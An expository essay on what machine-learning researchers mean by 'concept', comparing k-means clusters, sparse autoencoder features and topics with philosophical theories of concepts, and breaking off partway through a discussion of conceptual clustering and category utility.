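# What counts as a concept in unsupervised machine learning, and how concepts differ from topics

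## Clusters, topics and concepts in learned representations

Unsupervised learning is the part of machine learning in which an algorithm finds patterns in unlabelled data. A supervised algorithm gets photographs labelled "cat" or "dog" and learns to label new ones, while an unsupervised algorithm gets only the photographs. It may sort them into groups, or extract a few quantities that account for most of the variation among them. There are no correct labels to score the result against, so people have to decide afterwards what the groups or quantities represent. Researchers who apply such methods to text, images and the insides of neural networks often call the results "concepts". Whether that word is correct depends partly on what a concept is and partly on what the algorithms do.

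### Turning text into vectors

These methods usually start from a representation, which is the vector of numbers that a model computes for an input. The vector typically contains hundreds or thousands of numbers. An embedding is a vector that represents a word, a passage or an image, positioned so that its distances from other embeddings carry information about the items.

For words, the idea behind this is the distributional hypothesis that words occurring in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. The linguists Joos, Harris and Firth formulated it in the 1950s. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a Cantonese loanword that few English readers know. Someone who reads that ongchoi is delicious sautéed with garlic and superb over rice, and who has seen spinach and chard in similar sentences, will correctly guess that it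 is a leafy green (water spinach).

Counting gives a crude mechanical version of the same inference. In one count over Wikipedia, the word "digital" had "pie" nearby 5 times, "data" 1,683 times and "computer" 1,670 times. For "information" the counts were 5, 3,982 and 3,325, and for "cherry" they were 442, 8 and 2. Each word is now a vector of three numbers. The usual way to compare two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

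$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products. The denominator corrects for their lengths, since otherwise a common word would seem similar to almost every word just because its counts are large. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. With the counts above, the cosine is 0.996 for "digital" and "information" and 0.018 for "cherry" and "information".

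Modern systems learn their embeddings instead of counting, often by contrastive learning, which draws the vectors of nearby items together and pushes the vectors of randomly chosen items apart. The word-embedding program word2vec is an early and simple case. It gives every word a random vector and then works through a text. On reaching "apricot jam", it moves the vectors for "apricot" and "jam" slightly closer, draws a few random words such as "matrix" and "Tolstoy", and moves "apricot" slightly away from those. As Jurafsky and Martin set it out, each step lowers the loss

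$$L = -\log \sigma(c_{+} \cdot w) - \sum_{i} \log \sigma(-c_{i} \cdot w)$$

where $w$ is the vector of the target word, $c_{+}$ that of its real neighbour, the $c_i$ those of the random words, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Nobody has to label anything, since the running text supplies the pairs.

The same method works on units larger than words. *From Topic to Transition Structure* (Dury, 2026) applies it to short passages from 9,766 books. Training pulls together the vectors of passages that appear close together in the same book, and other passages in the same training batch replace the random words. In each case, a researcher decides what counts as "nearby", and that decision strongly affects what closeness between the trained vectors means.

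### Clusters and dictionaries

Given a collection of vectors, the simplest thing to do is to group them. A cluster is a group of items that lie close together under a chosen measure of distance, and k-means is the most familiar way to find some. The user picks a number, k. The algorithm places k centres at random, assigns every vector to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between vectors and their centres. (For vectors of length 1, the squared distance between two of them is 2 minus twice their cosine, so "close" and "high cosine similarity" come to the same thing.)

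K-means normally returns 100 clusters when set to find 100, even if the data contain no groups. It can also return different clusters when the random starting centres change. Dury ran it on the same 24.96 million passages with six values of k, the number of clusters. The clusters were broad at k = 50, such as "direct confrontation", and narrow at k = 2,000, such as "sailor dialect". Dury calls the clusters concepts at every value of k, but k-means itself provides no basis for choosing among the six sets.

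K-means puts each item in exactly one cluster, even when several concepts apply to it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can represent an item with several concepts at once. It is a second network that takes the vector of activity at some point inside another neural network and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, began using SAEs this way because a network's individual units tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret one by one.

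Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, give the standard version. An encoder $E$ turns the activity vector $h$ into a list $z = E(h)$, several times longer than $h$ and mostly zeros. A decoder $D$ multiplies each dictionary direction by its entry in $z$ and adds up the results. Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the activity that a large body of text produces:

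$$\mathcal{L} = \|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in $z$, weighted by $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active entries and a worse reconstruction. Counting the nonzero entries would measure sparsity more directly, but the count stays flat under small changes to $z$, so gradient-based training can't use it. With the sum of absolute values, training could shrink every entry of $z$ and lengthen the dictionary directions to compensate, which would lower the penalty without making $z$ sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing every direction at length 1. Another common design, the Top-k SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries (a different k from the one in k-means).

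A feature of an SAE is one entry of its dictionary together with its activation on inputs. Features have no names at first, so a person or a language model reads the inputs that activate a feature most and writes a label that seems to fit. The loss has terms for accuracy and sparsity but none for meaning. The expectation that features will be meaningful rests on the hypothesis that a network's activity is at least approximately a sum of a few meaningful directions. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more strictly, for a structure that predicts a concept and also causally affects what the model does with it, and a dictionary entry does not necessarily meet that standard.

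### Four passages

Four invented passages, two on a ship and two in a country house, are enough to show why the choice of word matters.

| | Farewell | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| **Ship** | She held his hand at the rail until the purser sent the visitors ashore. | The mate threw down the chart and told the captain he would drown them all. |
| **Country house** | He kissed his mother in the hall, and the carriage took him down the drive. | The brothers shouted about the will over breakfast until the maid left the room. |

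These can be paired by setting, with the two ship passages together and the two house passages together, or by act, with the farewells together and the quarrels together. In Dury's terms, the setting belongs to what a text is about and the act to what it does. Dury's own example is a narrator seized by horror in a South American rainforest and a guest lying awake in an English country house, troubled by a still figure on the landing. The two scenes share no setting and hardly any vocabulary, but in both a character confronts something that should not be there.

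Both ways of sorting are correct. An editor compiling an anthology of sea stories needs the rows of the table, and a critic writing about how novels handle partings needs the columns. The only other way to make two pairs is along the diagonals, with the ship farewell joined to the house quarrel and the ship quarrel to the house farewell. This partition is just as tidy, but it is hard to think of anyone who would need it. Which partition k-means returns depends on whether setting or act makes the larger difference to the input vectors.

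### What machine-learning papers mean by "concept"

The literature has never settled on a definition of a concept. An early paper, *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019), calls defining one "not easy" and instead lists desirable properties: an example of a concept should be meaningful on its own, resemble the other examples, and matter to the model's prediction. In *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) found that the definition still varied from paper to paper. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, complain that most discussions of "concept learning" don't formally define either word.

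Four usages come up again and again. Applied to "farewell", they look like this:

- A set of examples. For Zhang and colleagues a concept is a set of data points, so "farewell" is the collection of all farewell passages, or more exactly of the points where a model places them.
- A direction. Under what Barez and colleagues call the linear representation hypothesis, "farewell" is an arrow in the space of vectors, and how far a passage extends along the arrow measures how strongly the concept is present.
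- A region of a space. In *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) a user supplies passages with and without farewells, and the concept corresponds to the part of the space where the positive examples fall.
- A latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that helps to generate the data. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts this way, as hidden causes of the numbers inside a network.

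The number of concepts in the table depends on the definition used. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) defines a concept as a latent variable with a limited number of possible values. On that definition, the act is one concept and "farewell" and "quarrel" are two of its values, whereas someone who defines concepts as sets would count them as two concepts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) adds another possibility, arguing that the basic unit may be a curved surface, which SAEs in practice split across many local and partly redundant features.

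Barez and colleagues define a concept, without specifying its geometry, as a "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across different instances or contexts. For example, the word "bank" is ambiguous, but the concept of a financial institution stays the same wherever it appears. A slightly stronger working definition is that a concept is a pattern that recurs across different contexts and supports predictions about new cases. Barez and colleagues don't require a concept to support predictions, but recurrence alone seems too easy to satisfy.

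### Three questions about the groupings

An algorithm could return any row, column or diagonal of the table as a group. We might call a group a concept if knowing that a passage belongs to it helps us predict other things about the passage. "Farewell" seems to qualify, because if we know that a fifth passage is a farewell, we can guess that somebody is about to leave and that the next scene may well take place somewhere else. But "at sea" also lets us guess about the weather, the crew and how easily characters can get away from each other. Requiring predictions therefore seems to count against the diagonals, but it doesn't obviously favour the columns over the rows.

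That makes it harder to say whether a topic is a concept or something else. A topic is what a text is about, and statistical topic models represent each one as a distribution over words. Researchers use "topic" and "concept" inconsistently. *Concept Component Analysis* lists topic as an example of a concept, alongside tense and sentiment. Dury contrasts concepts with topics and presents discovering concepts as an advance on finding topics. Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that SAE features, which much of the field treats as concepts, are thematic components of the data rather than directions for steering a model. Some of this disagreement is probably only about terminology, but some of it concerns what the methods recover.

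A readable label is weak evidence that a method has found a concept and not just a convenient grouping, since a person who looks at a handful of passages for long enough can usually find something they share. Agreement between repeated runs would be better evidence, but runs often disagree. Squires and Ravikumar point to findings that the same SAE can extract very different concepts from the same data when only the random seed changes. It is easy to check whether an algorithm has recovered the setting or the act in the four passages because somebody wrote them to a plan, but no such plan exists for 24.96 million passages from Project Gutenberg.

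## Philosophical accounts of what a concept is

A reader can predict something about a passage from knowing that it is a farewell or from knowing that it takes place at sea, so prediction alone doesn't show which of the two is a concept. Philosophers and psychologists have studied what concepts are for much longer than engineers have, and most of their theories imply some test that a learned representation could pass or fail. Their theories were about human minds, so the tests need some adapting for machine learning.

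### What kind of thing a concept is

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Concepts* (2005) distinguishes three views. On the mental representation view, the default in cognitive science, a concept is something in a thinker's mind from which thoughts are built. Someone who believes that Dave is taller than Cathy has mental symbols for Dave, for Cathy and for being taller. On the ability view, having the concept CAT (philosophers write concepts in capitals) means being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. On the abstract object view, a concept is roughly the meaning of a word, and it exists whether or not anyone grasps it. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" refer to the same man but differ in meaning, so someone can learn something from hearing that Orwell was Blair.

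Defenders of the ability view object that inner symbols need meanings too, so positing them leaves meaning unexplained. Their opponents reply that abilities also need explaining, and that the best available explanation is inner parts that can recombine. Critics of the view that concepts are abstract objects ask how a mind could grasp something that has no causes or effects.

Engineers who say that a model "has" a concept usually assume the mental representation view, since sparse autoencoders and similar tools are designed to find something inside the network. But the evidence is often an ability. For Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, a system has a concept if a simple classifier trained on the network's vectors can learn to tell instances from non-instances. That ability belongs to the network and the classifier together, and the network may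 never use the information the classifier relies on. Researchers who study only a model's answers tend to mix the views differently. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats a concept as a set of rules, such as those for a haiku, and *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) adds that knowing the rules lets one recognise or produce examples.

The difference affects what counts as evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that it can make sense to say a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents that thought. On the ability view, the program might well have the concept, but someone looking inside it for a matching feature wouldn't find one. And if two networks have learned "the same" concept but represent it with different vectors, the concept has to be something more abstract that both vectors are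 instances of.

### Definitions, typical cases and theories

According to the classical theory, a concept is a definition made of simpler concepts that are individually necessary and jointly sufficient. For example, BACHELOR consists of UNMARRIED and MAN. A learned feature would pass the corresponding test if someone could write down conditions such that the feature activates on exactly the inputs that meet them.

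Formal concept analysis, which Otsuka (2024) describes in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, makes this precise. It starts from a list of items and their attributes. A formal concept is a set of items $E$ paired with a set of attributes $I$, where $I$ contains exactly the attributes that all the items in $E$ share, and $E$ contains exactly the items that have all the attributes in $I$. In the four invented passages, the attributes are "ship", "country house", "farewell" and "quarrel". The two ship passages form a concept because they share only "ship" and no other passage has it. The two farewells form a concept in the same way. The ship farewell and the house quarrel share no attributes. Every passage trivially has all the attributes in an empty set, so the only concept that includes both of them contains all four passages.

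This excludes the diagonals and keeps the rows and columns, but only because of the attributes on the list. Adding the attribute "ship farewell or house quarrel" would let a diagonal back in. As Otsuka notes, choosing the relevant attributes takes domain knowledge, and extracting it from experts was one of the main obstacles in early AI research.

Attempts to define concepts also have a poor record. Philosophers long defined knowledge as justified true belief, but Edmund Gettier published counterexamples in 1963, and dozens of papers later they still don't agree on a replacement. Psychologists object to the classical theory for a different reason. People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, and are quicker to judge that an apple is a fruit than that a plum is. The classical theory is consistent with this but doesn't explain it.

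According to prototype theory, something falls under a concept if it has enough of the typical properties or, in geometric terms, if it lies closer to that category's average member than to any other's. A representation of farewells should then respond strongly to typical farewells and weakly to odd ones, such as a goodbye by telegram. K-means clusters nearly meet the geometric condition by construction, since the algorithm assigns every vector to the nearest average. If prototype theory were a complete account of concepts, almost any k-means cluster would plausibly count as one, which seems too permissive.

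In exemplar theory, people compare a new case with remembered members of a category instead of the category's average, so a reader recognises a farewell by its resemblance to particular farewells. Exemplar theory and prototype theory make different predictions when a category consists of several scattered groups, because the average may then lie where there are no members. One could compare the theories on a learned representation by checking whether closeness to individual known members predicts membership better than closeness to their mean.

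Both theories have trouble with a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon. Most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. The "theory theory" explains this by treating a concept like a term in a scientific theory, which gets its content from its role in that theory. A representation passes the raccoon test if it follows the underlying facts when appearances change. For example, a representation of leaving should not apply to an actor rehearsing a goodbye, but should apply to a man who slips out at night to leave his family without saying anything. But if content depends on a person's whole theory, two people with slightly different beliefs about dogs don't share the concept DOG. By the same reasoning, a network might not keep the same concepts after further training.

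Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces is probably the closest of these accounts to what embeddings look like. A conceptual space has a few interpretable dimensions, such as hue or pitch, grouped into domains such as colour and taste. As *Grounding Psychological Shape Space in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) explains, a property like RED is a convex region in a single domain. APPLE has one region per domain, together with weights for how much each domain matters and information about how the domains correlate. A region $C$ is convex if for any two points $x$ and $y$ in it, everything on the straight line between them is in it too:

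$$t x + (1-t) y \in C \quad \text{for all } 0 \le t \le 1$$

According to *From Conceptual Spaces to Quantum Concepts* (2024), Gärdenfors required convexity because of experiments on how people divide up the space of colours and because convex regions are relatively easy to learn.

A simple test of convexity is to ask whether the points between the vectors of two farewells also count as farewells. This is informative only if the labels come from a separate source, such as readers, because the regions that k-means draws around its centres are always convex, and so is the set of points beyond a threshold along a direction. The result also depends on the coordinates, since bending a space can make a convex region non-convex. Gärdenfors wanted dimensions that mean something to people, and the dimensions of a learned embedding usually don't.

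### Concepts as parts of thoughts

The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor were more concerned with how concepts combine. Evans's generality constraint rests on an argument that goes roughly as follows:

1. To think that a is F, a person exercises two abilities, one for thinking of a and one for thinking of something as being F.
2. Each is the same ability whatever the person combines it with.
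3. Someone who can think that b is G has an ability for b and another for G.
4. So someone who can think both of these thoughts can also think that a is G and that b is F.

Clapp and Duhau (2011), in *Varieties of the Generality Constraint*, quote Evans's description of a thought as "lying at the intersection of two series of thoughts". For the four passages, the two series are a row and a column of the table. A model that can represent a farewell on a ship and a quarrel in a country house should also be able to represent a quarrel on a ship.

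Evans exempted category mistakes from his generality constraint, so a person who can think that two is prime needn't be able to think that Caesar is prime. He also conceded that human thought may only approximate the constraint. Clapp and Duhau argue that the constraint leaves three things unspecified: what counts as being able to think something, what entertaining a thought involves, and how many of the substitutions a thinker has to manage. If all three are specified strictly, the constraint is implausible even for people, and if all three are specified leniently, it is nearly trivial. Anyone who applies it to a network therefore has to say how many unfamiliar combinations the network must handle and what counts as handling them.

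Fodor's requirement is that concepts be compositional. The usual argument for it has these steps:

1. People can think an unlimited number of thoughts, including ones that nobody has had before.
2. A finite mind can do this only by building thoughts from a finite stock of parts.
3. The method works only if the content of a whole thought depends on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged.
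4. Concepts are those parts, so a concept has to make the same contribution to every thought that contains it.

Some researchers reject the second step because they think neural networks offer an alternative to such parts. If the argument is sound, though, it causes problems for the view that concepts are prototypes. A typical pet fish is brightly coloured, but neither a typical pet nor a typical fish is, so the prototype for PET FISH doesn't come from the prototypes of its parts. CHAIRS THAT WERE PURCHASED ON A WEDNESDAY doesn't seem to have a prototype at all. One response is that a prototype is only part of a concept and that a separate core does the combining, but this leaves open what the core consists of.

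### Testing Fodor's criteria on neural networks

Lovering and Pavlick based experiments on five conditions that Fodor set out in 1998: concepts act as mental causes and effects, apply to things in the world, are constituents of thoughts and of one another, are often learned, and can be shared between people. They left out learning, because there is little dispute that networks learn, and derived four tests from the other conditions.

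The researchers generated images in 18 classes with made-up names and 1,000 training images each. Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes and one of two kinds of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Five image networks, three of them pretrained on other data, turned the images into vectors. Linear classifiers then predicted the class or a single attribute from each vector. To erase an attribute, they found the direction that best separated its values and removed the differences between vectors along that direction.

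| Test | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Change one attribute of an image, keep everything else fixed, and check the predicted class | About 98% correct |
| Same type everywhere | Train a classifier for an attribute on some classes and apply it to others | Around 75% in the harder setting, higher with more varied training |
| Modular | Erase one attribute and try to read all three | Largely passed: the erased attribute mostly disappears and the others survive |
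| Causal | Erase one attribute and check whether class predictions lose it | All five networks failed |

The second test is based on a point about inference. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, it follows that turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "rabbits" is the same concept both times, not just a similar one. In the harder setting, the classifier had seen each layout with only one shape and one kind of edge, and guessing would have given 33% for layout and shape and 50% for edges. Grounding was less secure when colour predicted the class. When 99% of the daxes were red and the other classes were similarly tied to colours, the pretrained networks classified about 75% of new images correctly once colour no longer helped, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

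The most informative result is the causal failure, in which class predictions still reflected layout after the researchers had removed the layout information that a classifier could read. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may represent "horizontal ovals" as a separate unit, alongside "horizontal" and "oval", and rely on that unit to predict the class. They also examined whether networks combine the attributes into a class layer by layer. Overall error rates roughly fitted this explanation, but for most networks the mistakes on individual images didn't match until the final layer.

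The erasing may also be at fault, since it removed only one direction, but removing more damaged the other attributes too. Lovering and Pavlick noted that newer, non-linear methods might give a different answer, so networks may still have concepts in Fodor's sense. The experiment does show that being able to read an attribute from a vector is weak evidence that the system uses it. The tests also require a list of the right attributes in advance, which someone who has just run an unsupervised method on a library of novels doesn't have.

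### Role and invariance

Otsuka sorts accounts of concepts by the mathematics behind them. Abstractionism, the tradition behind definitions, leads to hierarchies like those of formal concept analysis. The similarity approach, which includes prototypes, exemplars and word embeddings, relies on distances. Of the other two approaches, one defines a concept by how its features depend on one another, and the other by what stays the same under change. These two approaches matter most here because they give a philosophical basis to the idea of a pattern that recurs across contexts.

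The functional approach goes back to a complaint that the German philosopher Hermann Lotze made in 1874. If forming a concept means ignoring differences, then cherries and raw meat give us the useless concept RED JUICY FOOD. Lotze thought that the features of a concept constrain one another, as in $S = F(a, b, c)$, rather than just adding up, as in $S = a + b + c$. ("Functional" here refers to mathematical functions, not directly to what a thing is for.) For example, the way an animal breathes has to suit the way it moves, and flying animals usually have lungs rather than gills. Grasping the concept ANIMAL means knowing something about which combinations of features are possible.

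Geometrically, such a constraint defines a surface. The equation $x^2 + y^2 = 1$ uses two coordinates, but the points that satisfy it form a circle, which is one-dimensional. Someone who knows the constraint and one coordinate can narrow the other down to at most two values. The functional approach makes prediction central because a concept likewise lets us infer features we haven't observed from ones we have. In a farewell, for example, who is leaving, who is staying and what happens next all constrain one another, whether it takes place on a ship or in a country house.

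Relations alone do not determine what a concept is about. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) describes two imaginary communities that live in very different worlds and share no concepts, but happen to use the same words with the same statistics. A model trained only on their text could not determine which world a word referred to. However, *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that predicting text is enough to produce representations organised much like human concepts. The two claims are compatible if text can supply the structure of concepts without determining what they are about. For example, an algorithm might find the pattern that farewells share, but a reader would still have to supply the name "farewell".

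The invariance approach, which Otsuka traces to the philosopher Ernst Cassirer, starts from a set $X$ of possible inputs and a group $G$ of transformations of them. In a group, every transformation can be undone, doing nothing counts as a transformation, and carrying out two in a row gives another member. A representation $\phi$ is invariant under $G$ if

$$\phi(g(x)) = \phi(x) \quad \text{for all } x \in X,\ g \in G$$

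A good representation of whose face is in a photograph doesn't change when the camera moves. This invariance alone is easy to achieve, since a function that returns 7 for every input is invariant under all transformations. Otsuka pairs it with equivariance, $\phi(g(x)) = \psi(g)(\phi(x))$, where $g$ is a change to the input and $\psi(g)$ is a matching change in the representation. For example, the part of a network that represents which way the face is pointing should change as the face turns.

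Swapping the settings of the four passages while leaving the acts alone preserves the farewells and the quarrels as groups. Swapping the acts preserves the ship passages and the house passages. Swapping both is also a legitimate transformation, and it preserves the diagonals, which pair passages that differ in both setting and act. Splitting the representation into independent parts, one for each kind of change, doesn't help, because "swap the setting" and "swap both" are mathematically as good a pair of basic changes as "swap the setting" and "swap the act".

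Invariance gives a precise meaning to "the same across contexts" only after someone has decided which changes count as changes of context. Otsuka accepts that writing down the transformations for a given concept is very hard, except for general ones such as shifts and rotations. This is even harder for text, because there is no obvious way to move a scene from a ship to a country house and back without losing anything.

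### Whether "concept" names one kind of thing

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks psychologists would do better without the word "concept". In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery (2010) defines a concept of dogs as the information about dogs that a person retrieves from long-term memory by default, in every context, when thinking about dogs. He argues that people typically have several such bodies of information about one category: a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory. These contain different kinds of knowledge, are often used in different mental processes, and probably develop in different ways. Few scientific generalisations would therefore hold for all of them, so Machery concludes that "concept" doesn't name a natural kind. He thinks scientists should drop a term that doesn't name one unless keeping it clearly does more good than harm.

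Some of the evidence comes from how people extend what they know to new cases. Similarity explains many of these judgments well, but tree experts often reason from causal mechanisms instead. In another study, between 20% and 80% of participants, depending on the example, accepted both sentences in pairs such as "in a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "in a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Machery takes this as a sign that these participants' prototype and theory are separate concepts.

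Weiskopf (2010), in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, agrees that concepts are varied but thinks that they form a functional kind, a class whose members do the same job. On his account, vision may use prototypes too, but conceptual prototypes differ in that they recombine freely with other concepts. Machery finds this line arbitrary, because it would be odd to deny that some prototypes were concepts if they worked like all the others in sorting and reasoning but combined with only a limited number of them. Hampton (2010), in *Concept talk cannot be avoided*, objects on more practical grounds that without the word "concept" it is hard to explain what makes a prototype, some exemplars and a theory all representations of dogs, or to study how they interact as a child learns.

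Other critics dispute the claim that prototypes, exemplars and theories have little in common. Virtel and Piccinini argued that Machery lacks good evidence that prototypes and exemplars take part in different processes. In *A Response to Machery's Response*, Virtel objects that Machery weakened the argument in reply, claiming only that theories would still be different. In a commentary published with Machery's article, David Danks showed that all three can be written as graphical models, which are networks of variables and their dependencies. Machery answered that a shared formalism does not imply a shared kind of process. This seems right, since equations for predators and prey, nerve impulses and money share a formalism but describe different kinds of process.

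Machery concedes that the harm done by the word "concept" is partly speculative, and Hampton's objection shows that dropping it would have drawbacks. There is more reason to be cautious in machine learning, where researchers use the word for sets, directions, regions and latent variables, which have even less in common. They can avoid much of the problem by saying which tests a representation has passed.

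### The requirements and their conflicts

Leaving aside strict definitions, which few everyday concepts seem to have, the theories suggest that a representation of a concept should meet these requirements:

- It responds to the differences that matter for the concept, and ignores ones that merely go along with them, as colour did with the daxes.
- It allows for better and worse examples, and perhaps occupies a convex region.
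- It supports inferences to features that nobody has observed yet.
- It stays the same when the context changes, while still telling different concepts apart.
- It combines with other concepts and contributes the same thing each time.
- The system's behaviour depends on it.
- Different people or systems can share it.

Some of these conflict with each other. Typical examples don't combine predictably, as the pet fish example shows. Inferences draw on background theory, and the more of that theory we count as part of a concept, the harder it is for two systems to share it. Convexity conflicts with Lotze's constraints, at least if "between" means along a straight line, because the midpoint between opposite points on a circle is its centre, which isn't on the circle. Otsuka adds that fitting concepts closely to the data at hand makes them more likely to fail on new data, so concepts that summarise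 a library well may not fit a book added later.

Under the working definition, a concept is a pattern that recurs across contexts (invariance) and supports predictions about new cases (inference). The other requirements count only as further evidence. The setting "at sea" can meet the requirements of both invariance and inference, and it combines with farewells and quarrels as easily as "in a country house" does. These theories do not rule out a topic being a concept, so a preference for acts over settings needs some other justification.

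## What a concept adds to a cluster

The data alone don't supply that justification, because how alike two passages are depends on how much each kind of difference counts. A clustering algorithm would group the four passages by act if its measure of similarity made farewells more alike than ship passages.

### The same passages on different scales

Suppose a model represents each of the four passages by two numbers. The first is $+a$ for a ship and $-a$ for a country house, and the second is $+b$ for a farewell and $-b$ for a quarrel, so the passages lie at the corners of a rectangle. If we group them by setting, the centre of the ship passages is $(a, 0)$, and each ship passage lies a distance $b$ from it. The same holds for the house passages, so the total squared error, which k-means tries to minimise, is $4b^2$. The other groupings into pairs work out similarly:

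$$E_{\text{setting}} = 4b^2 \qquad E_{\text{act}} = 4a^2 \qquad E_{\text{diagonal}} = 4(a^2 + b^2)$$

The diagonals always have the highest error. Of the other two, the one with the larger weight has the lower error. With $a = 3$ and $b = 2$, the errors are 16 for setting and 36 for act. If we double the second number for every passage, the errors become 64 and 36, so act now has the lower error, although the passages are the same.

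A single run of k-means may not even find the better grouping. Suppose $a$ is larger and the algorithm starts with its two centres on the two ship passages. Each house passage then joins the ship passage with the same act, and the algorithm stops at the grouping by act, because every passage is already nearest to its own centre. With two starting passages picked at random, this happens in a third of runs. (Repeating the run and keeping the lowest error fixes this, but it doesn't help with choosing the scale.)

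Nobody sets $a$ and $b$ by hand in a real embedding. They come out of training.

### Counting shared properties

In the 1960s the physicist Satosi Watanabe proved a theorem showing that we can't avoid weights by counting how many properties two passages share, at least if every possible property counts. He named it the theorem of the ugly duckling, because it seems to imply that an ugly duckling resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

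Four passages form 16 possible sets, including the empty one. If each set corresponds to a property, then the two farewells share four properties: the set of just those two, the two sets that add one other passage, and the set of all four. The ship farewell and the house quarrel also share four. For $n$ items, every pair shares $2^{n-2}$ of the $2^n$ properties. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, measures resemblance as the number of shared properties divided by the number that at least one of the two items has. By this measure, any two of the four passages have a resemblance of $4/12$, or one third.

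The natural response is that most of these sets aren't real properties, but some ways of narrowing them down still leave every pair equally similar. If we count only properties that something actually has, every pair still scores one third. If we count only the most specific properties, such as being a farewell on a ship, no two passages share any, so every pair scores zero. Blumson instead keeps the properties and weights them by how natural or important they are.

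The theorem assumes that all properties count equally, and it shows that counting properties can't determine how much weight each should get. A trained embedding gives some differences much more weight than others, so the theorem doesn't show that distances in the embedding are arbitrary or that all groupings are equally good.

### What distances alone can determine

Once the distances are fixed, there is still the question of how to get from them to groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no method can have all of three properties that sound reasonable:

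- Scale invariance: multiplying all distances by the same positive number doesn't change the groups.
- Richness: for every possible way of dividing up the items, some set of distances makes the method return it.
- Consistency: moving members of the same group closer together, and members of different groups further apart, doesn't change the groups.

The contradiction takes only a few steps:

1. By richness, some distances $d_1$ make the method put all four passages in one group, and other distances $d_2$ make it return something else, such as a grouping by setting.
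2. Shrink $d_2$ until every distance is smaller than the corresponding one in $d_1$. By scale invariance, the method still groups by setting.
3. Going from $d_1$ to the shrunken $d_2$ only moves members of a single group closer together. By consistency, the method still returns one group, which contradicts step 2.

This argument uses richness only to guarantee that the single group and one alternative are possible results. *On the Discrepancy Between Kleinberg's Clustering Axioms and k-Means Clustering Algorithm Behavior* (2017) confirms that the conflict remains for points in Euclidean space, such as embeddings.

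A good method may not need all three properties, so the theorem is less damaging than it sounds. K-means with k = 2 isn't rich, since it never returns three groups. It isn't consistent either, and *How To Overcome Richness Axiom Fallacy* (2022) notes that this made the consistency requirement controversial. Consistency is also odd because moving a group's members closer by different amounts can turn the group into two tight clumps, and a consistent method still has to keep the group whole.

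A method that returns nested groups can keep the old group and add the two clumps inside it. In *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) prove that versions of the three properties adapted to hierarchies can all hold at once. Infinitely many methods satisfy them, and many of these return hierarchies that are incompatible with one another. But any finite number of these methods agree on the groups that are separated widely enough from everything else. So Kleinberg's theorem is no reason to doubt a cluster with a wide gap around it.

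Hierarchies don't settle the case of the four passages, though. Any two groups in a hierarchy are either nested or share no members. The ship passages and the farewells share one passage, so no hierarchy contains both. All these results also take the distances as given, so they don't determine whether $a$ or $b$ should be larger.

### Requiring a description

In 1980 the computer scientist Ryszard Michalski proposed conceptual clustering, in which the quality of a grouping depends partly on how well one can describe its groups. *Knowledge Acquisition Via Incremental Conceptual Clustering* (Fisher, 1987) splits the task into two problems: finding useful sets of objects, and finding a useful concept to describe each set. The quality of the description, such as its simplicity or fit, has to influence which sets the system chooses. Running k-means and then asking a language model to name the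 clusters therefore isn't conceptual clustering, because the groups are already fixed when the model names them.

If descriptions can only join attributes with "and", this requirement excludes the diagonals. "On a ship" and "farewell" each describe a pair exactly, but describing the ship farewell and the house quarrel together takes an "or". The requirement doesn't distinguish the rows from the columns, because they all have short descriptions. Whether it excludes the diagonals also depends on the vocabulary, as with formal concept analysis.

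### Requiring predictions

Fisher's program COBWEB judges groups by what they allow one to predict. Its measure, category utility, comes from the psychologists Mark Gluck and James Corter, who wanted to predict effects such as people recognising something as a bird faster than as an animal or a robin. For a division into $n$ groups $C_1, \dots, C_n$, where $A_i = V_{ij}$ means that attribute $i$ has its $j$-th value, it is

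$$CU = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_k P(C_k) \sum_i \sum_j P(A_i = V_{ij} \mid C_k)^2 - \sum_i \sum_j P(A_i = V_{ij})^2\right]$$

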